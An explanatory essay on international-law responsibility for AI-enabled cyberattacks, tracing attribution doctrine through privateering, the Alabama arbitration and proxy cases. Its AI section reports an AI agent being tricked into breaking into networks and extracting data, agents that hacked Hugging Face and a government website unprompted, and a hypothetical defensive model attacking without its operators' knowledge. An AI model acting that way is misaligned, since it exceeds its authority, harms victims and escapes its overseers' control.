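# State and Private Responsibility for AI-Enabled Attacks in International Law

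## States, private actors and AI agents in international law

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state must answer to other states for a harmful act and what it then owes them. Governments apply it to the acts of soldiers and officials, and also to cyber operations, which reach their targets through computer networks. Since 2025, some attackers have used artificial intelligence (AI) to carry out much of a cyber operation, including systems that can find a weakness in a network, steal passwords and copy data with little human help. The law that applies depends heavily on who is behind such an attack. International law mostly regulates states, according to the *Note on the structure of articles* in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work on cyber operations. Private people and companies answer mainly to national courts.

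Suppose an intruder uses an AI system to break into a foreign hospital's network and lock the patient records. The harm to the patients would be the same whether the intruder was an army, a contractor, a militia or a company.

### Whom the rules bind

States must respect one another's sovereignty. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, which appeared on the blog EJIL: Talk! in 2026, Tsvetelina van Benthem sets out the two bases for finding a violation in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study in which international experts applied existing law to cyber operations. The first is infringement of another state's territorial integrity, and the second is interference with or usurpation of its inherently governmental functions.

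States disagree about how serious an intrusion must be to violate sovereignty. France argues that any unauthorised penetration of a victim's systems by a state is enough, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit. The United Kingdom has questioned whether sovereignty is a separate rule at all, a view no other state shared when Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) surveyed the field in *The Plea of Necessity*. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) attributes the disagreement to a trade-off in which a government that accepts the rule gains protection against foreign intrusions but gives up some freedom to run its own operations abroad.

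Non-intervention is narrower because it concerns coercion. According to one government's position in the Cyber Policy Portal, the traditional threshold is high, and the principle bars one state from coercing another into taking or refraining from a course of action. The ban on force comes from Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) restates as a rule that states may not threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Chatham House notes that states have agreed that sovereignty and non-intervention apply to their activities in cyberspace but still disagree about how.

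On the usual view, a criminal gang that breaks into a foreign network does not breach any of these duties. *Beyond State-Centrism* (Schmitt and Watts, 2016) says that private actors classically mattered to international law only as the "agents, proxies, or chattel of States". The Cyber Law Toolkit treats attribution to another state as a precondition for any violation of sovereignty, but also records disagreement over whether non-state actors can violate territorial sovereignty on their own.

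Private attackers do face domestic law. The two principal cybercrime treaties, the Budapest Convention and the new UN Convention against Cybercrime, focus on criminalisation and cross-border enforcement and do little about state responsibility, according to an article in Just Security. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant acted knowingly or, in certain circumstances, intentionally, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Wilful blindness can satisfy a knowledge requirement, so a person who deliberately avoids learning of the misuse may still be convicted. The Act also lets victims with qualifying losses sue.

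*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that these laws assume a human intended the break-in, an assumption that AI agents call into question. In July 2026, Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by AI agents. Civil law may be more adaptable. That same month, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English private law can generally resolve non-deliberate AI harm through contract, negligence and professional duty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the taskforce left open how to treat agents that work autonomously through many steps and how to attribute damage when several AI systems in a supply chain contributed to it.

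### Attribution and breach

The standard text on when a state answers for conduct is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), generally known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is the UN body that codifies international law. Its Articles are not a treaty, but states accept most of them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Article 2 requires two elements for an internationally wrongful act:

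- attribution, meaning that the act or omission counts as the state's own under international law;
- breach, meaning that this conduct violates an international obligation of that state.

Attribution is simplest for state organs, such as armies, ministries and intelligence services. Article 4 covers organs of every kind and rank, local as well as central. Conduct in an official capacity is attributable to the state whether the official is a junior employee or a minister. Under Article 7, such conduct remains attributable even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

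A state is not responsible for private conduct merely because the person or company involved is linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. The International Law Commission remarks that such broad responsibility is possible in theory, but international law avoids it in order to confine responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation and to recognise that people can act on their own account. The Commission's example is the Tellini case of 1923, in which members of an international commission charged with marking the Greek-Albanian border were assassinated on Greek territory. Jurists advising the League of Nations replied that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue and try the culprits. The state would then be answering for its own failure, under an early form of what lawyers now call due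 diligence.

However, a state is responsible for the conduct of private persons if they exercise governmental authority under its law, if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own. International courts have disagreed about how much control is required.

The word "attribution" can be confusing because security companies use it to mean technical attribution, which is tracing an intrusion to a machine or a person. Canada distinguishes this from legal attribution and from political attribution, which is publicly denouncing a culprit (its position is reproduced on the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attribution* page). The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) emphasises that only legal attribution can establish a wrongful act. An investigator may therefore be certain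 which person carried out an attack and still not know whether a state is responsible.

Attributing an act to a state does not establish that the act breached international law. When a ministry breaks a commercial contract, for example, the act is the state's, but it is not in itself a breach of international law. A breach also does not generally require bad intent. Unless the obligation includes a mental element, as the ban on genocide does, "it is only the act of a State that matters", in the words of the International Law Commission.

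### What the victim may do

Classification matters in practice because several responses are available only against a state. The table follows the Articles and the survey by Arimatsu and Schmitt.

| Response | Must the attack be attributable to a state? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation or civil suit | No | An offence or claim under domestic law |
| Retorsion (an unfriendly but lawful act) | No | The response itself breaks no international obligation |
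| Diplomatic claim that the state stop and make reparation | Yes | Breach of an obligation |
| Countermeasure | Yes | Proportionate, without force, temporary, and meant to make the state comply |
| Plea of necessity | No | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, and no other way to protect it |
| Self-defence | Disputed | An armed attack |

Arimatsu and Schmitt think most victims will probably turn to retorsion. The United States expelled Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions after the interference in its 2016 election. In 2020 the European Union imposed a travel ban and asset freeze on six individuals and three entities over several operations, including WannaCry, the 2017 North Korean ransomware attack that disrupted medical care in the United Kingdom. A government can take such steps without any legal finding against another state. Germany says in its position on the Cyber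 Law Toolkit's page that EU cyber sanctions on a person or entity do not in themselves imply that Germany attributes the conduct to a state.

Countermeasures are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as hacking back into the responsible state's networks. Before taking them, the victim must demand that the responsible state comply with its obligations, and must offer to negotiate. Countermeasures may not involve force or aim to punish, and they must stop once the responsible state has complied. They must also be proportionate to the injury, so a victim may not use a countermeasure that would do excessive damage, even if it would end the attack.

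According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, a victim state that takes countermeasures against the wrong government commits a wrongful act of its own, even if its reading of the evidence was reasonable. A state cannot take countermeasures against a criminal group with no state behind it. It may be able to take them against the state where the group operates if that state has breached its own duty of due diligence, but this is contested.

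Necessity fills part of this gap. Article 25 of the Articles allows a state to depart from an obligation when that is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, whoever the attacker is. Arimatsu and Schmitt give the example of a non-state group attacking from a state that cannot stop it. The host state has committed no wrong, but the victim state may still be able to act against the group on the host's territory without being responsible for violating its sovereignty.

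They list healthcare among the interests that are undoubtedly essential, along with power, food and clean water. But a government cannot meet the test simply by labelling a facility "critical infrastructure". The plea also fails if the response would seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, or if the victim contributed to the situation. A brief intrusion with limited effects would be unlikely to meet these conditions.

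Self-defence is the only response in the table that permits force. It requires an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has confined to the gravest uses of force. Many cyber operations cause serious disruption without physical damage, and states have not settled whether these can qualify as armed attacks. Arimatsu and Schmitt found that by 2021 no state had relied on self-defence to respond to a cyber operation. They also describe a continuing dispute over whether the right covers attacks by groups acting without a state.

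### AI agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Its user describes a problem in ordinary language. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the agent then fills in missing details, makes assumptions and works with other tools and services. Its deployer is the state, company, group or person that sets it to work. In the older legal sense used in the Commission's commentary, a state's "agents" are those who act on its behalf.

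*Acting with AI* (2026) examines who is acting when an agent carries out a plan: the human who gave the instruction, the developer who built the agent's capabilities, or the system that selected the path. The answer depends largely on what the human decided, and three situations need to be distinguished.

A human may use AI as a tool. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) gives the example of North Korean hackers who allegedly had ChatGPT generate fake identity cards of South Korean government and military employees, then used the cards to deceive researchers, activists and journalists into giving up sensitive information. The hackers carried out the deception themselves and used ChatGPT much as they might have used a human forger.

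A human may instead delegate the attack to an AI agent. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked Claude Code into attacking targets including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude found vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and extracted data with minimal supervision. People chose the targets and wanted the result, but Claude carried out most of the steps.

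Finally, an agent may attack without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a developer of computational tools. In September, the press reported that another OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. Legal responsibility in such cases was still untested in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). The head of Hugging Face said at the time that the company would not pursue legal action.

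The boundaries can be unclear within a single operation. For example, a deployer might order an agent into one system, and the agent might break into two more on the way. The deployer can also be difficult to trace. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) discussed a security lapse that exposed private communications between AI agents. It reported that 17,000 human operators controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each, and warned that identity and accountability become much harder to trace at that ratio.

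Lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. At a workshop on AI and military cyber operations in November 2025, some participants argued that AI changes such operations in degree, not in kind, so existing law is generally sufficient. Others pointed to the pace of development and to attacks on a scale that could exceed states' capacity to respond. The Lieber Institute's report on the workshop concluded that existing law still applies. But the workshop took place eight months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and both operations described in the report had human attackers who wanted them to succeed.

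An unprompted attack by an AI model is harder to fit into criminal law, because the prosecutor may find nobody who intended it. Intent is less of an obstacle to holding states responsible, since most of their obligations do not depend on it. The incidents of 2026 involved companies, or companies and governments. Van Benthem, in EJIL: Talk!, describes a hypothetical case to which the law between states would apply, in which a government deploys an AI model to defend itself and the model, without its operators' knowledge, launches an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty.

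## Privateers and the duty to restrain private warships, to 1907

For about six centuries, the letter of marque separated public from private violence at sea. It was a government commission that allowed a private ship to capture enemy vessels. Both the ship and the people who sailed in her were called privateers. Governments used privateers to damage an enemy's trade without paying for a larger navy, and owners and crews took part mainly for the money. *‘True, Publick and Notorious’* (Kert, 2021) describes the War of 1812, between the United States and Britain, as the last international conflict in which privateers played a major role.

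### How a letter of marque worked

The steps below come from the US statute of 26 June 1812, as printed in Historic Fort Norfolk's *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*, and from Kert's account of the commissions and courts. The British system was practically identical.

1. The owners applied in writing. They gave the ship's name, tonnage and armament, their own names and addresses, and the intended size of the crew.
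2. The owners and the commander gave a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for a crew of more than 150, with at least two guarantors who had no stake in the ship. They promised that the crew would obey US law, treaties and the government's instructions, and that they would pay for any damage done in breach of these.
3. The government issued the commission. It described the ship, named her captain and applied only to a specified enemy. An American holder could take any British vessel, armed or unarmed, public or private.
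4. The crew captured a ship, usually a lightly armed merchantman, and brought her to a port in the United States or a friendly country. They could not unload or sell the cargo on the way.
5. The captors filed a claim in a prize court. A judge without a jury examined the captured ship's papers and her crew's answers to a fixed set of questions, then either condemned her as lawful prize or ordered her return. If the captors had acted without probable cause, the judge could also award damages against the owners and commander.
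6. The owners, officers and crew divided the proceeds under their written agreement. If they had none, half went to the owners and half to the officers and crew. Two per cent of the net prize money went to a fund for the wounded and for the widows and orphans of the dead.

The commander also had to keep a journal of the voyage and give it to customs officers on return. The President could revoke the commission at any time, and the crew could be tried for offences on board on the same terms as naval sailors. But most of this supervision came after the fact. At sea the captain chose the targets, and Kert notes that privateers had no obligation to attack or defend anything.

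The prize courts often decided a case in three to four weeks, and they tended to favour the captor. They did not prevent every fraud. A two-ton open boat called the *Lark* arrived in Portland, Maine, on the deck of the 140-ton ship it had supposedly captured. The customs collector suspected that the two crews had arranged the capture to smuggle goods. In New Brunswick, the lieutenant governor stopped issuing letters of marque early in 1813 because of complaints about false commissions and staged captures.

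Kert counts just over 600 American privateers in the War of 1812, which held at least 1,172 letters of marque between them, and at least 44 privateers from the British colonies of New Brunswick and Nova Scotia. In December 1814, the Lloyd's insurance underwriters reported that the Americans had captured 1,175 British vessels, 373 of which had been recaptured or released. Kert estimates that American privateers took between 1,470 and about 1,600 prizes over the whole war, compared with 162 for the US Navy. Privateering was still risky, since only 27% of the American privateers made more than one cruise.

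Figures for the Napoleonic Wars are less reliable. In *Licensed to Hack*, published by Wavell Room, Laurence Thomson puts the number of British letters of marque at up to 4,000. The piece is an argument for reviving the practice rather than a naval history, so the number is best treated as a rough upper limit.

### What separated a privateer from a pirate

Without a commission, a captured privateer could not claim treatment as a prisoner of war and could expect to hang as a pirate. *Pirates of the Cyber Seas* (Dwan, Paige and McLaughlin, 2022) recounts how, in 1582, almost 400 men from a French raiding party were executed by their captors because they could not produce a commission, although they were obviously acting for the French Crown. By 1812, privateers carried many copies of their commission and left one aboard every ship they took.

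A valid commission did not protect all privateers equally. In the War of 1812, the privilege of parole and exchange applied only to privateers with 14 guns or more, which excluded 90% of the American vessels. Hundreds of American privateersmen spent months or years in British prisons.

A letter of marque covered one cruise of three to six months, and the owners needed a new letter if they changed the captain, sold or renamed the ship, or altered her rig. A crew that exceeded its commission did not automatically become pirates. The usual consequences under the 1812 Act were return of the ship, damages, a claim on the bond or loss of the commission.

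Peace was more dangerous, because privateering was lawful only during war. According to Dwan and colleagues, European governments issued commissions freely in wartime and revoked them afterwards, but many crews carried on. After the Peace of Utrecht in 1713, large numbers of privateers in the Caribbean lost their sponsors and turned to piracy, using the same ships and methods as before. Britain responded with mass hangings in Atlantic ports during the 1720s.

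### Abolition in 1856 and the American refusal

Britain gave up privateering before any treaty required it. At the start of the Crimean War, the Crown announced that it did not intend to issue letters of marque and wished to confine the war to the "regularly organized forces of the country" (declaration of 28 March 1854, reproduced by GovInfo). France made a matching commitment. When the war ended, the powers meeting in Paris made this wartime arrangement a general rule.

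The first article of the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* of 16 April 1856 (ICRC) declares that "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". The other three articles protected most neutral trade and required blockades to be effective. The declaration's stated purpose was to end legal uncertainty that had caused disputes between neutral and warring states.

The major naval powers also had less use for privateers by then. Dwan and colleagues point to the growth of professional navies, and Kert to steam power, iron hulls and heavier guns, which private merchant ships could not match. Lemnitzer's *‘That Moral League of Nations Against the United States’* argues that the Declaration was also meant to isolate the United States and then force it to accept abolition. Some British observers thought the plan had backfired. In August 1856, The Spectator's *Mr. Marcy on Privateering* complained that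 Britain had given up its own privateers without disarming the Americans.

The Declaration binds only the states that join it, which now number 65 according to lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856*. The United States has not joined. The American government accepted most of the text but regarded privateers as "a strong arm of defence and aggression", in the words of a House of Commons speaker recorded in Hansard in July 1857. In 1856 Secretary of State William Marcy offered to give up privateering if the other powers agreed to exempt private property at sea from capture altogether. Without that exemption, large navies could still seize merchant ships after countries with small navies had given up privateers, their substitute for warships.

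Washington tried again in 1861, after the Civil War had begun and the Confederacy had turned to privateers. *Mr. Dayton to Mr. Seward* reported that Britain and France would accept American accession only if it had no bearing on the conflict with the South. That condition removed much of the immediate benefit of joining, and the United States never did.

The US Constitution still gives Congress the power to "grant Letters of Marque and Reprisal", in Article I, Section 8. Devin Lynch, writing for Aspen Digital, regards that power as broad but considers privateering illegitimate under international law. Dwan and colleagues date wide acceptance of the ban on privateering to the early twentieth century, though they acknowledge that some writers disagree. A letter of marque could therefore be valid in an American court and still put the United States in breach of its obligations to other states.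 In December 2025, before the 2026 US memorandum on private cyber operations, a senator introduced a bill to authorise letters of marque against drug cartels.

### The *Alabama* arbitration

The Paris Declaration dealt with governments that licensed private raiders. The American Civil War raised the question of what a neutral government must do when private companies on its territory build warships for a belligerent.

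Britain proclaimed its neutrality on 13 May 1861, but Confederate agents still went to British shipyards for vessels to attack the North's merchant fleet. *Swords into Plowshares* (Park 2021) describes how the Laird yard near Liverpool built the most famous of them under the name *Enrica*, with the cover story that she was for the Italian government. The American envoy, Charles Francis Adams, urged Britain to detain her. The foreign secretary replied that he could not act without evidence, so the US consul in Liverpool collected letters from Confederate agents and sworn statements from sailors.

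The ship left on a supposed trial run before the order to stop her arrived. She took on guns in the Azores and entered the Confederate navy as the CSS *Alabama* on 24 August 1862. In two years she captured about sixty Union merchant ships and whalers. She was a commissioned warship, not a privateer. The private actors were the builders, agents and recruiters who had supplied her from Britain.

British law contributed to the failure. In the case of another ship, the *Alexandra*, an English court held that the main neutrality statute, the Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819, prohibited fitting out and arming a warship but not building one.

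After the war the two governments agreed to arbitrate. Trans-Lex's *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain, 1871 (Washington Treaty)* contains three rules for the arbitrators to apply. First, a neutral government had to use due diligence to stop anyone in its territory from arming or equipping a ship that it had reasonable ground to believe was intended for war against a friendly power, and to stop such a ship from leaving if it had been specially adapted there for war. Second, it could not let either side use its ports as a naval base, or to recruit men or obtain more weapons. Third, it had to use due diligence in its ports, and over everyone within its jurisdiction, to prevent breaches of these duties. Britain stated that it did not accept the rules as the law in force during the Civil War, but it agreed to be judged by them.

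Five arbitrators, from the United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil, met in Geneva and considered each ship separately. Their award of 14 September 1872, in Trans-Lex's *Alabama Claims Arbitration 1872*, includes these findings:

| Ship | What happened in British territory | Was Britain at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | Officials failed to act on US warnings in time, and colonial ports later admitted her | Yes, unanimously |
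| *Florida* | She left Liverpool despite warnings, and a court in Nassau released her | Yes, by four to one |
| *Shenandoah*, before Melbourne | She left London as a merchant ship, and agents converted her near Madeira | No, unanimously |
| *Shenandoah*, from Melbourne onwards | She secretly recruited men in the port | Yes, by three to two |

The arbitrators held that a neutral must exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for either side in the war. Park reads this as weighing the burden of acting against the harm of not acting, so that a greater danger to the Union required greater care by Britain. The arbitrators also held that Britain could not excuse itself by pointing to its limited power to intervene under its own law or to the Nassau court's decision to release the *Florida*. The Confederacy's later commissioning of the ships was no excuse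 either, because a commission could not undo the violation of neutrality that had produced them.

Britain had to pay $15.5 million in gold, which Park puts at about $330 million in today's money. The tribunal excluded the far larger American claim that the raiders had prolonged the war, and by three votes to two it refused to award the cost of hunting them.

The arbitrators held Britain responsible for its own omissions and did not treat the *Alabama*'s captures as British acts. But an omission could have large consequences. Because officials in Melbourne had negligently allowed the *Shenandoah* to recruit crew there, Britain was responsible for everything the ship did after leaving.

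A House of Commons motion of March 1873, also in Hansard, called the resulting obligations "oppressive and impracticable". That seems overstated, since the tribunal cleared Britain over the *Shenandoah*'s disguised departure and unanimously found it not at fault for five other raiders. The stronger objection is that the arbitrators applied rules the parties had chosen for the case, so the award is poor evidence of what international law required in 1862. It matters more as an early model for the general duty of due diligence that courts developed in the twentieth century.

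### Converting a merchant ship into a warship

A government might get around the ban on privateering by taking over a merchant ship in wartime, calling it a warship and sending it out to capture trade. Under the 1907 *Hague Convention VII relating to the Conversion of Merchant Ships into War-Ships* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), a converted ship has the rights and duties of a warship only if it is under the "direct authority, immediate control, and responsibility" of the state whose flag it flies.

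The converted ship must also carry the external marks of its state's warships. Its commander must be a commissioned officer on the navy's list, its crew must be under military discipline, and it must obey the laws of war. The government must announce the conversion as soon as possible. The delegates could not agree on whether a state may convert a ship on the high seas, so they left that question open.

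The naval historian Michael Crawford writes that the treaty's purpose was to reaffirm the abolition of privateering. The United States did not join this treaty either. Its conditions nevertheless remained relevant after converted merchantmen ceased to be a problem, because the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) defines a warship in much the same way.

A privateer had needed only a state's permission to fight, but the Hague rules required a state to control any ship that fought for it and to accept responsibility for that ship.

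### Piracy without a crew

The Hague conditions are written for warships with people on board. The modern definition of piracy, in Article 101 of UNCLOS, also depends on having people on board. The main part of that definition, which appears in the United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS*, covers illegal acts of violence, detention or depredation (plunder) that the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft commit for private ends. On the high seas, they must direct the act against another ship or aircraft, or against people or property on board it.

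In early 2017, Houthi rebels from Yemen hit the Saudi frigate *Al Madinah* with a remote-controlled boat full of explosives, killing two sailors. *Autonomous offender ships and international maritime security law* (Petrig 2021) examines whether attacks of this kind can be piracy. The word "ship" is general enough to cover new technology, but the requirement that "crew or passengers" commit the act is harder to meet. A remote operator may be on shore, and someone who launches a more autonomous boat may do so far from the target and long before the boat strikes.

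One answer is to read the definition in light of modern technology, as lawyers often do with the law of the sea, so that a remote operator counts as crew. In *The Commission of Maritime Crimes with Unmanned Systems*, Petrig objects that piracy is also a crime, and that courts should not stretch criminal definitions by analogy, because people must be able to know in advance what is punishable. Petrig concludes that this stricter approach leaves considerably less room to fit unmanned craft into the existing provisions.

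Petrig's objection is persuasive when someone steers the boat from land. The case for calling the attack piracy is probably better if the operators are on a private ship nearby, because the crew of one ship is then attacking another. Enforcement would be awkward in either case, because the law allows a navy to arrest the people on board a pirate ship, and an uncrewed boat has no one on board.

Teillet (2023) lists the requirement of private ends, along with that of violence, among the challenges in the definition of piracy. It is unclear, for example, whether a rebel group with political aims acts for private ends. A boat operated by a state's navy is not a private ship, so an attack by one ordinarily raises questions of state responsibility rather than piracy.

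### Are hackers modern privateers?

Writers often compare hackers who work for governments with privateers. Dwan and colleagues find that both attack a sponsor's rivals for profit, prefer soft targets and work outside the armed forces with a high degree of autonomy. In 2020, for example, US prosecutors accused two Chinese hackers of working both for their own gain and for China's Ministry of State Security. The sponsor's motives can also be similar. A government that cannot suppress a form of crime may tolerate it as long as the criminals attack someone else.

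The parallel with a licence is looser, because a privateer had a written commission with a named captain, a specified enemy and a bond, whereas a hacker may have only an understanding that the police will not interfere.

Deniability is also a weaker parallel than it appears. Dwan and colleagues write that privateers concealed their status and produced their letters only if captured, but Kert's evidence from 1812 suggests otherwise. Privateers flew false flags to approach a target, but they raised their own before fighting and had to prove their commission in court to keep the prize. A hacker usually wants to stay hidden even after the theft. The *Alabama*'s builders, who used a false name and invented an Italian buyer, are a closer precedent.

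Hackers also have no equivalent of the prize court, where a judge in 1812 could examine a captured ship and return it if the captors had made a mistake. No court can make copied data secret again, or reverse the harm to patients after an attack on a hospital. Lynch adds that cyberspace offers few prizes to seize, that malware carries no flag to show whose it is, and that a counterattack may hit the wrong system or spread beyond its target. To address some of these problems, Thomson proposes certified training, criminal liability for unauthorised escalation and a modern equivalent of prize courts. Those safeguards might discipline the hackers, but they would not make the operation lawful towards the state whose networks it entered.

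The most serious legal difference is that privateering belonged to the law of war between states, while most state-backed hacking takes place outside any armed conflict, where even a genuine letter of marque would have given no protection. During an armed conflict, a private hacker who directly participates in hostilities is a civilian whom the enemy may lawfully attack while the participation lasts. If captured, the hacker generally cannot claim prisoner-of-war status or immunity from prosecution, whatever the sponsor authorised. Dwan and colleagues conclude that the comparison may help explain relationships and motives but has no current value as a legal classification.

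A written licence would also make it harder for the sponsoring government to deny involvement. Cyber letters of marque would record the government's instructions or grant of authority, so they would probably give victims much of the evidence they need for attribution. Without such a document, a victim has to prove the relationship another way, usually by showing how far the government directed or controlled the attackers.

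## When courts treat a proxy's acts as a state's, 1980–2008

A proxy is a person or group outside the state that acts for it or with its backing. Governments that use proxies rarely leave written orders, so judges have had to decide how much state involvement makes a proxy's conduct the state's own. Four cases shaped the answer. The first concerned militants who seized an embassy, and the second concerned rebels the United States had armed. The third and fourth concerned the Bosnian Serb army's links to Belgrade, and the two courts that heard them disagreed about the test. The International Law Commission completed its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001, between the third case and the fourth.

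### An attack that a state later adopts

On 4 November 1979, militants stormed the US embassy in Tehran, seized its archives and took its staff hostage. The operation lasted about three hours, and no Iranian police, soldiers or officials tried to stop it. The United States sued Iran in the International Court of Justice. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff (Judgment)* (1980), better known as *Tehran Hostages*, the court divided the events into two phases and reached a different conclusion on attribution for each.

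The first phase was the attack itself. The militants had no official status, so the attack could be Iran's own act only if a state organ had assigned them that specific operation. Three days before the attack, Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's religious leader, had called on students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel to force the return of the deposed Shah. The Court thought it would be going too far to read this general appeal as authorisation to seize the embassy, especially since the militants reportedly claimed the plan as their own. Khomeini was also said to have telephoned that evening to congratulate them, but praise after the event did not change the fact that they had acted independently.

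Iran was still responsible for its own inaction. Diplomatic law required it to protect the embassy, and it had shown it could. When attackers took the ambassador prisoner in February 1979, Revolutionary Guards and a deputy prime minister arrived promptly and freed him. In November, the authorities did nothing, although they knew of their duty, had the means to respond and received repeated calls for help.

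The second phase began once the militants held the building. On 5 November, the foreign minister announced that their action had "the endorsement and support of the government". On 17 November, Khomeini decreed that the hostages would remain until the United States handed over the Shah for trial and returned his property. Other Iranian authorities followed this policy. The Court held that their approval and the decision to prolong the occupation made the continuing detention an act of the Iranian state and the militants its agents.

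The *Tehran Hostages* ruling is narrower than it may sound. Iran's leaders applauded a continuing crime and used it to put pressure on another government. They also seem to have been able to end it. When militants occupied the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah that same week, Khomeini told them to leave. The ruling gives little support for treating a finished attack as a government's own act if the government merely praised it.

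### The contras and the CIA's own crews

In the early 1980s, the United States used two groups against the left-wing government of Nicaragua. The contras were Nicaraguan rebels with their own organisations and leaders. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) hired the second group, operatives from other Latin American countries, and called them "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". The International Court of Justice dealt with both groups in its 1986 *Military and Paramilitary Activities (Judgment)*, usually called *Nicaragua*.

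The hired operatives' acts were easier to attribute to the United States. The Court found that the US President had authorised a government agency to lay mines in Nicaraguan ports, and that people paid by the agency had laid them in early 1984 on its instructions and under the supervision of US agents. For several raids on oil facilities and a naval base, the CIA supplied a mother ship and the US administration supplied speedboats, guns and ammunition. US nationals helped to plan and direct the raids, and the operatives carried them out. The Court attributed the mining and the raids to the United States, although it had no proof that US military personnel took a direct part.

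The Court assessed the evidence for each raid separately. It rejected Nicaragua's claim about an air attack on Managua airport in September 1983, for which a contra group had taken responsibility. According to a press report, the group had bought the aircraft from the CIA, but nothing showed that the CIA had planned the attack. The Court accepted the claim about the port of Corinto, where raiders destroyed five oil storage tanks the following month. When a reporter asked President Reagan about the CIA's role, he defended covert action in general and declined to discuss particular operations. The Court treated his answer as an admission that the United States had something to do with the raid, but not necessarily that its personnel were directly involved.

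The contras were harder to classify. The United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised their main force. Edgar Chamorro, one of its former leaders, swore that the CIA had chosen or approved its political leadership and general staff. Nicaragua argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy, and that any murder, kidnapping or torture they committed was therefore an act of the United States.

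The Court first considered whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so much under its control, that they should be treated as one of its organs. Under this test, known as complete dependence, a state is responsible for everything such a group does. In the early years the contras could not carry out their most significant operations without American support, but they kept fighting after Congress stopped authorising military aid in October 1984. The Court also lacked the evidence to say how far Washington had actually used the potential for control that the contras' dependence gave it.

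A state may still be responsible for particular acts of a group that fails this test. To establish that responsibility, the International Court of Justice (1986) required proof that the state had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the violations occurred. The Court held that even a decisive American role in financing, training and supplying the contras, selecting their targets and planning their whole operation was not enough, because the contras could well have committed the abuses without American control.

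The United States was therefore responsible for its own acts, including arming and training the contras, while the contras remained responsible for theirs. The CIA had also prepared a manual for the contras that recommended "neutralizing" selected judges and police officials and hiring professional criminals for certain jobs. The Court held that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by distributing the manual, but did not attribute any resulting killings to the United States. This distinction follows from the rule because encouraging a crime is different conduct from committing it, though it is hard to accept intuitively when the advice came from a state agency and the victims were the people it described.

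### Why the Yugoslavia tribunal chose overall control

The next major ruling came from the ICTY (1999), the UN tribunal for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, which was hearing appeals in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against civilians and prisoners in 1992. The tribunal could convict him of "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions only if the conflict was international. After the Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia on 19 May 1992, the fighting between the Bosnian government and the Bosnian Serb army looked like a civil war, unless the Bosnian Serbs were acting on behalf of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

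The prosecutors argued that a general link between the two armies was enough and that the law of state responsibility was irrelevant. The appeal judges disagreed. Under the Third Geneva Convention, irregular fighters can be lawful combatants only if they belong to a party to the conflict, and the judges took this to imply that the party must control them. They cited a 1969 case in which an Israeli military court found that captured Palestinian fighters did not belong to a party to the conflict, because no government at war with Israel accepted responsibility for them. Humanitarian law had no test of its own for the degree of control, so the judges turned to the law of state responsibility and had to decide whether *Nicaragua* was right.

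In *Tadić*, the ICTY Appeals Chamber decided that the "effective control" test was too strict for organised groups. If a state hires an individual for one unlawful job, it must have given specific instructions for that job before the act can be attributed to it. According to the passage in *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, from the case-law database of the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor, a military unit differs because it normally has "a structure, a chain of command and a set of rules", and its members follow its leaders. If a state has overall control of such a group, a court need not trace each act to a separate order from the state.

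Overall control still requires a state to do more than equip and finance a group. The state must also coordinate the group's military activity or help with its general planning, according to the International Crimes Database's summary of *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*. The judges found that Yugoslavia had done this for the Bosnian Serb army, so the conflict had remained international after May 1992. They reversed Tadić's acquittal on the grave breaches charges and convicted him.

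They also relied on earlier decisions. In a case about northern Cyprus, for example, the European Court of Human Rights had held Turkey responsible for the local administration's acts without examining whether Turkey controlled them in detail. That supports a looser test, although Turkey had many troops on the island, which made its control more obvious than a distant sponsor's.

### Srebrenica and the return to effective control

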